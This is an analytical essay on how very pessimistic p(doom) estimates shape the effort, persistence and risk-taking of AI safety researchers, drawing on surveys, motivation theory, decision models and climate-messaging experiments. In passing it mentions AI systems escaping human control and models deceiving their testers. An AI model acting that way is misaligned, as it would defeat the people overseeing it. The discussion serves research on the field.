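# How very pessimistic expectations affect the productivity and strategy of AI safety researchers

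## Expected odds of success in AI safety and three comparable fields

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. They worry mainly that people could turn a very capable system into a weapon, or that the system could escape human control. Many of them think it fairly likely that nobody will solve the problem in time. That belief could make a researcher work harder, give up, or devote a career to an approach that is unlikely to succeed. Most of the useful evidence about which effect it has, and on whom, comes from other fields where committed people expect to lose.

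### How pessimistic the field is

Insiders express this belief as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Some use the term to mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Published estimates span almost the entire range from 0% to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

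In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers at a small summit on existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more. So the typical leader in AI safety thinks humanity will probably avoid both outcomes, and at most a quarter of the group thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

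People who think AI is harmless don't become leaders in AI safety, so the group was already inclined to worry, and the published figures cover only the attendees who agreed to share their answers. One critic complained that the guest list favoured a single like-minded circle, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and that widely read memos had primed the attendees. But the memos were mostly about priorities, so they give more reason to doubt the survey's findings on spending than its findings on p(doom). The guest list may also have left out some of the most pessimistic people, such as those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have long given much higher estimates.

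The wording also matters, because the question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. A researcher with this view and one who fears that everyone will die might both answer 25%, even though they have very different outcomes in mind.

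Estimates are lower outside the safety field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, in which 1,321 researchers answered a similar question and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was 5% for three of the survey's four wordings and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. People who came to the public event, at Harvard, averaged 50.5% before it began. Self-selection probably explains much of that gap, although the question differed a little and more than two years had passed. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, judged the risk of a different disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by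 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities because it hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked what worried them most about AI. About 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation, but only 3% named existential risk. This does not contradict the 5% median, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. It does suggest that extinction is rarely the main worry of AI researchers at large, so any effect of that worry on people's work is mostly confined to the safety field.

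Unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts might explain part of the gap between the two groups. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those on the mailing list. The survey covered nine statements about AI risk and the experts' knowledge of safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. Field concludes that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with these ideas.

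In Field's survey, respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, as 77% did. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry are more likely to read the literature. Despite its title, the survey did not ask for anyone's p(doom). It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. They agreed much less than others that catastrophic risks are overblown, averaging 1.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

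### Four meanings of pessimism

A high p(doom) is a judgement about the world, and someone can hold it calmly. Discussions of pessimism in AI safety tend to merge this low estimate of success with hopelessness, doubt about one's own impact, and a belief that little time remains, but in practice people can have some of these without the others.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), publicly supported him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed despite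 having similar concerns about the company, so those concerns alone cannot explain their decisions.

One candidate for the missing factor is efficacy, the belief that one's own actions (self-efficacy) or one's group's actions (collective efficacy) can make a difference. Efficacy is logically separate from p(doom). A researcher who thinks that catastrophe has a 90% chance without her team's work and an 89% chance with it is very pessimistic, but she also believes that her team's work is enormously valuable. Her colleague who puts the risk at 10% whatever anybody does is more optimistic but has no sense of efficacy.

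In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He was writing about Jacob Tsimerman, who announced straight after receiving a Fields Medal that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Fear of extinction helped to draw Tsimerman into the field, as did doubts about the future of the mathematics he liked. He acknowledges that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians can.

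That admission suggests that efficacy in AI safety looks weakest at the level of the group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, yet executives and researchers are asking governments and rivals for restraint they do not think they can safely exercise by themselves, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes. A researcher can be fully confident in their own work and still believe that their company cannot safely slow down alone.

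How much time researchers expect to have is a separate question from how likely they think success is. The median respondent in the leaders' survey gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to put the risk higher, but the correlation was only −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 59 people. A researcher who expects seven years and good odds should plan quite different research from one who expects thirty years and bad odds.

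How hopeless people feel depends on their temperament as well as their forecasts. Psychologists distinguish dispositional optimism, a general tendency to expect good outcomes in life, from situational optimism, which concerns one domain, such as the future of wildlife or of AI. They usually measure dispositional optimism with a short questionnaire, the Life Orientation Test. A generally optimistic person can still be pessimistic about AI, so findings about generally optimistic people don't necessarily apply to people with a low p(doom).

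Research on strain at work uses two further measures. Burnout is a work-related state of exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Effort-reward imbalance compares the effort a job requires with the pay, security, respect and satisfaction the worker gets from it. Neither measure includes the odds of success. A safety researcher might burn out because the mission seems lost, or because the hours are long and the grant ends in June, and a survey that records only exhaustion would not show which.

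### Why climate, conservation and aid work are useful comparisons

Climate scientists, conservationists and humanitarian workers have faced poor odds for decades. Most climate scientists expect warming to pass the agreed limits. The problems in these fields are far too big for any one team, the trends improve slowly or get worse, and people mostly join out of conviction. Success also depends on governments and companies that can ignore the advice. David Krueger, an AI researcher, compared AI safety to climate change in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts from 2023 and early 2024. He pointed out that scientists have agreed about the climate for 40 or 50 years, yet the world still does not take effective coordinated action. He thinks the same inability to coordinate underlies the AI problem.

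The four fields differ in ways that limit how far a finding can travel from one to another.

| Field | Type of outcome | Feedback on results | Pay | What failure means for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Mostly threshold | Tests on present systems, none on the final outcome | Very high in some companies, modest elsewhere | Possibly death, along with everyone else |
| Climate science | Graded, with possible tipping points | Regular records of emissions and temperature | Academic and public-sector salaries | A harsher world, rarely the worker's own death |
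| Conservation | Graded for a landscape, threshold for a single species | Counts of animals and habitat, often over years | Usually low | Grief and lost work |
| Humanitarian work | Graded, life by life | Often quick and visible | Often low, with short contracts | Other people's deaths |

Preventing extinction is a threshold outcome, meaning that people either achieve it or fail, and partial progress counts for nothing. Climate change and humanitarian aid have graded outcomes, where every bit of progress has value. Half a degree less warming is worth having even after the world has missed its target, and saving forty people is worthwhile even in a camp of thousands.

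That contrast is a little too stark for AI, because some safety experts also consider disasters short of extinction. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running the world while humans live in something like a wildlife preserve. Nora Belrose put the chance of permanent extreme inequality at around 5% and the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. Lessons from climate science should apply better to researchers who consider such outcomes than to those who see only survival or extinction. Even for the second group, the odds of survival can improve incrementally, as in Gowers' calculation.

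Feedback is harder to get in AI safety. A conservationist can measure progress by counting birds, but AI safety researchers have no examples of the event they are trying to prevent, because today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by Axios. Researchers can test whether a current model deceives its users and whether a fix stops it. They won't know whether the fix still works in a far more capable system until somebody builds one.

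Pay complicates any comparison of who stays and who leaves. When Hubinger made his remarks, Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, Axios reported. Conservation charities can't offer their staff anything comparable. Money may keep despairing researchers in their jobs, so a low resignation rate at the big AI companies would be poor evidence of good morale.

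AI safety differs from the other fields in that some researchers think failure could kill them. Aid workers face risks from violence and disease, but a failed vaccination campaign does not kill the person who organised it. Hubinger's figure implies at least a one-in-ten chance of dying within ten years, several times the ordinary risk for someone in their thirties in a rich country. In a discussion of the leaders' survey, another safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would kill half of the people now alive. This implies a roughly 17% chance that he will die from a takeover. Studies of climate scientists or aid workers cannot show how believing this affects someone's savings, health or working hours.

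### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Theories of decision and motivation predict how low odds should affect effort, given assumptions about what people want. Psychologists use experiments to test whether people actually behave that way. If they tell a randomly chosen half of their volunteers that the chances are poor, and that half tries less hard than the rest, the message caused the difference. But the volunteers usually have little stake in the task and hear the bad news once, whereas a safety researcher may have lived with it for years.

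Surveys of working scientists reach people with a real stake in the outcome, but provide weaker evidence about cause. If pessimistic conservationists report more distress, the pessimism may have caused the distress, the distress may have made them more pessimistic, or a failing project may have caused both. Studies that follow the same aid workers before, during and after a posting at least establish the order of events, though something unmeasured may still affect both outlook and outcome.

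Case histories show how whole organisations acted when they had little hope of success, which experiments cannot do. Conservationists have mounted last-resort rescues of species, and some climate researchers have turned to solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). The records include the reasons people gave at the time, but we cannot test whether more hopeful people would have chosen differently.

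The evidence from AI safety is mostly testimony from posts, interviews and small surveys. It covers the relevant people and belief, but seldom includes a comparison group. It also tends to miss the researchers who despaired and left, who matter most to the question but are the least likely to answer a survey.

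## What low odds should do to effort and risk-taking, in theory

Someone who expects to fail still has to decide how hard to try and which approach to take. Psychologists have mostly studied effort, and their theories disagree about whether low expectations weaken it. The choice between a safe approach and a long shot is easier to analyse, using basic probability theory. The analysis gives pessimists a real argument for taking risks, but the argument is more fragile than it first appears.

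### Expectancy, value and effort

The standard account of effort is the expectancy-value model, in which motivation depends on how likely success seems and how much a person values it. Lumen Learning, an open-textbook publisher, writes the model as expectancy × value = motivation. Under this formula, someone who sees a 1% chance of success must value the goal fifty times as much to be as motivated as someone who sees a 50% chance. If expectancy is zero, motivation is zero however much the person values the goal.

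Few goals are worth more than preventing extinction, so the model allows for strong motivation even when the odds are poor. Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues (2022), in *Personal traits predict conservationists’ optimism about outcomes for nature*, suggest that a highly valued goal may likewise explain why conservationists keep working towards targets that many of them expect to miss. However, they did not measure motivation, and they found no earlier study testing the link among conservationists. Nobody cares eight billion times as much about humanity as about one child, so feelings also can't grow in full proportion to the number of lives at stake.

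The psychologist John Atkinson built the first mathematical version of the model in 1957 (Wigfield, Tonks and Klauda, 2009, *Expectancy-Value Theory*). He assumed that success is more attractive when a task is harder. If p is the probability of success and the attraction is 1 − p, motivation is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% and falls on both sides. Atkinson and his colleagues found such a peak in laboratory tasks among people who mainly wanted to succeed. For people who mainly fear failure, his theory predicts that even odds are the most unpleasant and that a hopeless task is easier to bear, because there is no shame in failing at something impossible.

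Outside the laboratory, people tend to value a goal more when they expect to reach it. Wigfield and colleagues report that the median correlation between children's belief in their own ability and the value they placed on maths and reading was 0.23 in first grade and 0.53 by sixth grade. In another study, which followed children through school, changes in their sense of competence accounted for over 40% of the variation in how their values developed. If adults are similar, a researcher who loses confidence may slowly come to care less about the goal, and its value would then do less to sustain her effort.

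Most of this evidence concerns people's confidence in their own performance, whereas p(doom) is a belief about an outcome that depends on many other people. Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues (2027), in *Motivation, Achievement, and Situated Expectancy–Value Theory*, distinguish personal expectations (whether I can do what the task requires) from outcome expectations (what will follow if I do), and count both as influences on what people choose to do. A researcher can be sure of finishing a good paper on deception in language models and still doubt that it will save anybody.

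According to motivation intensity theory, people avoid wasting energy, so their effort rises with a task's difficulty as long as success looks possible and worth the trouble, then drops sharply once it doesn't (Brinkmann, Richter and Gendolla, *The Intensity Side of Volition*). In one set of experiments, volunteers squeezed a handgrip harder as the required force rose from 50 to 150 newtons, but only weakly when it was an impossible 500. They also used more force than they needed, sometimes twice as much, which the theory does not explain.

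According to the theory, when people don't know how hard a task is, their effort depends on how much success matters. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a memory experiment with difficulty that changed from trial to trial, in which volunteers' heart activity indicated more effort as the reward rose from 1 to 15 to 30 Swiss francs. Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. On this theory, researchers should therefore keep working about as hard as the goal's importance justifies until they become convinced that success is impossible. A fall from 10% to "no chance" would reduce their effort more than a fall from 50% to 10%. However, these experiments measured effort over minutes, and people may pace themselves differently over a career.

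### Giving up an unreachable goal

Low expectations can also lead people to drop a goal altogether. Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003) argue in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* that this can be good for them. They define goal disengagement as withdrawing both effort and commitment from an unreachable goal. This avoids repeated failure and frees time and energy for other things. Finding a new goal and starting to pursue it, which they call goal reengagement, also helps.

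Wrosch and colleagues asked 115 American undergraduates how easily they gave up unattainable goals and took up new ones. Students who found either easier tended to report less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts, and those who struggled with both were the most stressed. In a second study, of 120 adults in Montreal, young adults who let go easily felt about equally well whether or not they tended to find new goals, but older adults who let go without finding new ones had particularly low emotional well-being. The researchers suggest that holding on to a goal they can't reach may be less harmful for such people than having no goal at all.

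In three more studies, *Giving up on unattainable goals* linked the ability to let go of such goals with better self-reported health and more normal daily rhythms of the stress hormone cortisol. These are correlations, and good health may itself make it easier to let go.

The wider evidence is more mixed. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) combines 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty. People who disengaged more had less distress (a correlation of −0.12), but they also made less progress on their goals (−0.13) and had more physical and social impairment (0.16), a category that includes burnout. Each of these correlations accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Positive well-being had almost no relation to disengagement but a correlation of 0.26 with reengagement. The reviewers rate the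 overall evidence as low to moderate. The lead author, Riddell, told Curtin University that the next step is to find out when people should persist and when they should change course.

Leaving AI safety does not remove the danger that made the work seem hopeless. A student who gives up on medical school can stop caring about the entrance exam, but someone who leaves AI safety expecting AI to kill her may still fear it. Several theorists cited in the same meta-analysis warn that people suffer when they stop pursuing a goal but remain attached to it, or when they keep working toward it after inwardly giving up. People also find it harder to let go of goals that fit their interests and values, which are the goals that draw them into a cause.

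A smaller goal may be better. A researcher could aim to make one kind of deception easier to detect instead of trying to guarantee humanity's survival. Her work would be much the same, but she would have a goal she could reach.

### Expecting the worst as preparation

Some people do their best work when they expect things to go badly. In *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, Norem and Cantor (1986) describe defensive pessimism, a strategy in which people set low expectations before a risky situation to protect their self-esteem in case they fail.

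The strategy also helps them prepare. *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) describes an anxious business traveller who imagines heavy traffic, a lost suitcase and a cancelled hotel booking, so she leaves early, packs a spare suit in her hand luggage and rings the hotel.

In *Defensive pessimism* (1986), Norem and Cantor found in experiments that people who rely on the strategy performed worse when something interfered with it. Later researchers got similar results when they distracted defensive pessimists before a task or put them in a better mood. Norem reports that defensive pessimists usually perform as well as optimists when nobody interferes, although they feel more stress. She thinks the fairer comparison is with equally anxious people who do not use the strategy. In a study that followed students through college, defensive pessimists'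 self-esteem rose, while that of other equally anxious students fell. The study did not assign strategies at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Much AI safety research already works like defensive pessimism. Researchers imagine how a model might deceive its testers, for example, then design a test to catch it. But defensive pessimism requires both low expectations and a belief that precautions work, so it gives little reason to think that researchers will work better if they believe doom is 95% likely whatever anyone does. Optimists who prefer not to dwell on what could go wrong also do worse when they have to, so a gloomy workplace could help some researchers and hinder others.

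### What one more unit of work is worth

A person can feel unmotivated and still have good reason to work. To see how the odds affect that reason, suppose that the probability of success p follows an S-shaped logistic curve as total effort E grows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + kE))

Here a sets the odds when nobody makes any effort, and k is the strength of each unit of effort, such as a year's work by one team. Rearranging the formula gives

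ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + kE

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each unit of effort adds the same amount, k, to the log-odds, but the gain in probability is the slope of the curve, k·p(1 − p), which depends heavily on the starting probability p.

| Current chance of success | Gain in probability per unit of effort | Gain in log-odds per unit of effort |
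|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25k | k |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475k | k |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099k | k |

If a team-year adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success, it raises a 50% chance to about 52.5%, a 5% chance to 5.5% and a 1% chance to 1.1%. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about a fifth as much at 5% as at 50%, and about a twenty-fifth as much at 1%. Extreme optimism lowers the return just as much, because a team-year adds as little at 99% as at 1%. The formula has the same shape as Atkinson's, with a peak at 50%, but his peak comes from the appeal of difficult achievements, while this one comes from the assumption that work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

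A return that is 25 times smaller can still be very large. Suppose a researcher's whole career adds only 0.0001 to the log-odds of success, and success saves the roughly eight billion people now alive. At even odds, that career saves about 200,000 lives in expectation. At 1%, it saves about 8,000, far more than most careers do. Low odds weaken the case for AI safety work compared with other causes, but the work remains valuable unless its effect on the log-odds is much smaller than this.

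Log-odds appeal to pessimists because doubling the odds of survival counts as the same gain however low the odds are. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) points out that the scale stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, where a small difference can matter a lot. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed using log-odds to judge work when survival looks very unlikely. But they are a poor measure of how much good a single project does. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds and raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, yet both save the same number of lives in expectation.

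Log-odds are more useful for tracking contributions that build on each other. Below 50%, each contribution makes the next one more valuable. If each team-year adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success, it takes 46 team-years to get from 1% to 50%. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 2.5. A pessimist who expects many others to join therefore has a much better reason to work than one who expects to work almost alone.

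Uncertainty about the odds lowers the return further. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* makes this argument about humanity's chance of a great future, rather than of bare survival. Someone might say 50% because she thinks the odds are even, or because she thinks the problem is equally likely to be very easy or almost impossible. In the second case, if she splits her belief equally between 99% and 1%, one more unit of work adds only 0.0099k in expectation, compared with 0.25k in the first. In general, the expected gain is k times [m(1 − m) minus the variance of the probabilities she considers possible], where m is their average. Forethought concludes that this effect only modestly reduces the value of such work.

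Suppose a pessimistic researcher puts the chance of success at 5% because she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the odds are even and a nine-in-ten chance that the problem is hopeless. All of the expected benefit of her work then comes from the case where the odds are even, so she should choose projects that would help in that case, while remembering that it is unlikely.

All of this assumes that more effort raises the odds smoothly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* doubted a similar formula because, for someone who starts from very low odds, it implies that even a hundred times more talent would probably fail. The commenter argued that some combinations of that many people could succeed. If so, an extra researcher could be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on who else is working on the problem.

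### When a long shot makes sense

Low odds also affect which research agenda (the set of problems and methods that a researcher or organisation chooses to pursue) is best. Suppose an agenda's progress follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. If success requires progress of at least T, its probability is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The table compares a safe agenda with a risky one that makes less progress on average but varies much more.

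| | Safe agenda (mean 60, SD 15) | Risky agenda (mean 40, SD 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if T = 100 | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| Chance of success if T = 50 | 75% | 40% |
| Average progress, if all progress counts | 60 | 40 |

When the threshold is 100, the risky agenda succeeds about 17 times as often, despite its worse average. When it is 50, the safe agenda is nearly twice as likely to succeed. At a threshold of 72, each has a 21% chance of success. If the outcome is graded rather than all-or-nothing, the safe agenda does better on average.

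Variance-seeking means accepting a worse average result in exchange for a wider spread of results. It can improve the odds of success only when the average result would fall short of the threshold, and it helps more as the odds get worse. One extra point of standard deviation makes up for losing 0.8 points of average progress when the chance of success is 20%, and 2.3 points when it is 1%.

A low chance of success doesn't by itself make an agenda a good gamble. An agenda whose results have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25 has only a 0.07% chance of reaching 100, which is lower than the safe agenda's chance. Researchers who want a long shot need to judge how good its best plausible results are, and they may easily overestimate those results for their own ideas.

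Biologists reached the same conclusion about animals looking for food. A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. According to the energy-budget rule, it should prefer a steady source of food if that will meet its needs, and otherwise a variable source with the same average. In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, switched between steady and variable rewards as the rule predicts. Later experiments on other animals gave mixed results, so the rule is more useful for explaining why a gamble can make sense than for predicting what animals will do.

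Economists say a failing bank is "gambling for resurrection" when it takes large risks in the hope of recovering. Suppose a bank owes 100 and has assets worth 90. If it plays safe, its owners get nothing. But it could take a gamble with a 25% chance of raising the assets to 130 and a 75% chance of reducing them to 60. The gamble lowers the assets' expected value from 90 to 77.5, but raises the owners' expected payoff from zero to 7.5. The creditors' expected repayment falls from 90 to 70. Many American savings and loan associations took risks of this kind in the 1980s, and taxpayers paid for much of the damage.

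The bird risks only its own life, whereas the bank's owners gamble mostly with other people's money. A safety researcher who tries a strange mathematical approach is closer to the bird, because if it fails she mainly loses her own time. A researcher who publishes a dangerous technique or risks the field's reputation on a stunt is closer to the bank's owners, because other people would bear much of the harm.

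### Weaknesses in the case for gambling

The threshold model treats all failures as equally bad, which is wrong if a failed gamble can reduce other people's chances of success. In the example, the risky agenda has a 16% chance of setting the field back (making less than zero progress), while the safe agenda has almost none. Suppose that such a setback ruins everyone else's prospects. With a threshold of 100, the safe agenda is then better for the world if the others' combined chance of success exceeds about 28%, and the risky agenda is better if it is lower. Possible harm to others is therefore a strong objection to the risky agenda for someone who thinks the rest of the field has decent prospects, but a weaker one for someone who thinks everyone is failing.

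It becomes stronger when many people reason the same way. Suppose several teams gamble independently, success requires at least one of them to reach 100, and a setback for any team makes success impossible. The chance of success is 7% with one team, 14% with five, 10% with ten and below 3% with twenty. If a field's odds are poor, it could make sense for a few teams to take such risks, but if every team did, the field would lose most of its chance of success.

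The case for gambling also requires more confidence about the odds than most people could justify. Suppose a researcher does not know whether the threshold is 50 or 100. The risky agenda does 35 percentage points worse than the safe one if the threshold is 50, and only about 6 points better if it is 100. To prefer the risky agenda, she has to be at least 85% sure that the threshold is 100. Leaders of the field gave estimates of catastrophe from 5% to 95% in the February 2026 survey, so few of them can cite expert agreement to justify that much certainty.

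Finally, a shared belief in failure can help cause it. Pienkowski and colleagues suggest that in conservation, believing that goals can be met might help people meet them. The logistic curve shows how this could happen. Imagine 100 researchers who each add 0.05 to the log-odds of success, in a field where the chance of success would be 0.7% without them and 50% if they all worked on the problem. Suppose each will stay only if their own work adds at least 0.1 percentage points to that chance. A researcher who expects the other 99 to stay would stay too, because her work would add 1.25 points. If she expected them all to leave, she would expect to add only 0.03 points, so she would leave. Whichever expectation all 100 share will therefore come true, and pessimists could seem to have been right even if their pessimism caused everyone to leave.

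Greater optimism would help that field only up to a point. If its members believed the chance of success was 99%, each would expect to add just 0.05 percentage points, and they would become complacent and leave. Optimism also wouldn't help enough if the problem were too hard. If the chance of success without any work were six in a million, all 100 researchers together would raise it to less than 0.1%, whatever they believed.

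## Experiments on hope, discouragement and effort

Psychologists can test parts of this theory by randomly raising or lowering people's hopes and watching what they do next. Discouraged people generally give up somewhat sooner, but there is little sign that they work worse while they keep going. The evidence on gloomy messages is more confusing, partly because a message about a danger changes several beliefs at once.

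### Optimism, persistence and performance

The closest experiments are in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015), which examines whether optimism improves performance as much as people think. Volunteers took a short practice test. The researchers then told a random half to expect a good result on the real test and the other half to expect a poor one. When the task was to guess strangers' ages from photographs, for example, they told volunteers to expect either 70% or 30% of their answers to be right, regardless of their practice scores. Each correct answer gave the volunteers a chance of winning $50. Other participants, the predictors, learned how the experiment worked and guessed how well each half would do.

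| Task | Test-takers | Score if encouraged | Score if discouraged | Actual gap | Gap that predictors expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages, online | 102 | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Maths, online | 203 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Maths, in person at Berkeley | about 109 | 54.4% | 54.0% | 0.4 points | 28.9 points |
| Maths, online, with a third group given no forecast | 301 | 38.4% | 45.0% | −6.6 points | 14.6 points |
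| Finding a hidden figure in 12 pictures | 310 | 5.6 found | 5.3 found | 0.3 found | 2.1 found |

None of the gaps in favour of the encouraged half was large enough to rule out chance. In one maths test the discouraged half did better, but that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for practice scores, so those people were probably better at maths already. Tenney and colleagues also told 60 new predictors exactly how hopeful each half had been about the age test, but they made the same mistake as the earlier predictors, expecting a gap of 14 points.

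These experiments were too small to exclude a modest benefit. The age test had about 50 people in each half, so the true effect of encouragement could have been up to about 9 points, which is still well below what the predictors expected.

Expectations did seem to affect persistence. In the last experiment in the table, volunteers searched crowded drawings for the children's book character Waldo, and could give up on any picture and move to the next. The researchers told half of them that they were skilled and should beat 75% of test-takers, and told the rest that they would probably finish in the bottom 25%. The encouraged half searched for 15.0 minutes on average, about a fifth longer than the discouraged half's 12.4, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The predictors had expected only a small difference in time, but a large one in the number of Waldos found.

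Taken at face value, the averages imply that people found one more Waldo for about every nine minutes of extra searching, while the typical find took less than three. They presumably found the easy ones first. Persistence may matter more in research, since a proof can be worthless until the final step, and Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism could matter more for tasks that depend on sheer effort. They also describe a 1990 experiment with a similar pattern, in which feedback that raised students' confidence led them to complete more word problems but not to get more of them right.

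Volunteers who scored as more optimistic on the Life Orientation Test searched for slightly longer (a correlation of 0.18) but found hardly any more Waldos (0.05). They also responded more strongly to the feedback. That result was exploratory, but if it holds up, bad news about their prospects may shorten how long people keep trying most among those who are generally optimistic.

The discouraged volunteers were not very pessimistic. In the age test they expected to get 44% right and got 39%, while the encouraged half expected 66% and got 43%. In the first maths test the discouraged half expected 47% and got 44%. So these experiments mostly compared inflated expectations with fairly realistic ones. Nobody had reason to think that success was out of reach, which is when motivation intensity theory predicts that effort will collapse. The results are therefore reassuring about the effects of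 realistic expectations, but provide little evidence about the effects of despair.

In another of the experiments, 80 volunteers read about characters such as Jane, who had invested in a business with a 65% chance of success. They thought the characters should know the true odds when making decisions that depended on them, such as how Jane should plan her other finances, but should overestimate the odds when they needed motivation to work hard. An AI safety researcher can't easily separate these situations, because she needs accurate odds to choose between an agenda that is likely to succeed and a long shot, and then has to work on her choice for years knowing those odds.

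### Gloomy and hopeful messages about the climate

Climate researchers have tested discouraging messages on far more people. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Another gave examples of successful collective action, including the restoration of the ozone layer. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

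Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate message on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task in which they searched for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention. But no intervention increased tree planting, which took more effort than sharing, and several reduced it, apparently including the gloomy message.

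Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why some interventions reduced tree planting. The gloom may have made people feel helpless, because someone who has just read about an enormous problem may think that planting a few trees is futile. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on a survey may not have wanted to do more.

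The more mundane explanation fits the pattern better. Two of the other interventions that seemed to reduce planting were not gloomy. One invited people to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions, then asked them 15 questions about the invitation. The other had them write a letter to a child about what they were doing for the planet. If helplessness were the main obstacle, the hopeful examples of collective action should also have increased planting, but they did not.

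When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them, and some of the negative effects remained. The adjustment is imperfect because the time people spent depended partly on both the intervention and their conscientiousness. Any message also had limited room to increase planting, since 53% of the control group completed all eight pages.

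Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, reanalysed the data for 51,224 of these people. No intervention increased tree planting among conservatives. Only one did among liberals, a brief statement that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the climate is warming mainly because of human activity. It included nothing about the chances of success.

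*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* reports another analysis, of the emotions of 5,167 people who read the gloomy text. The text increased their anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt, and increases in these feelings predicted more climate-friendly behaviour. Indifference predicted less, and it predicted inaction better than helplessness did. This is further evidence against the helplessness explanation, but it is not conclusive, because people who care about the climate may both feel worse after reading such a text and do more, without the feelings causing the action.

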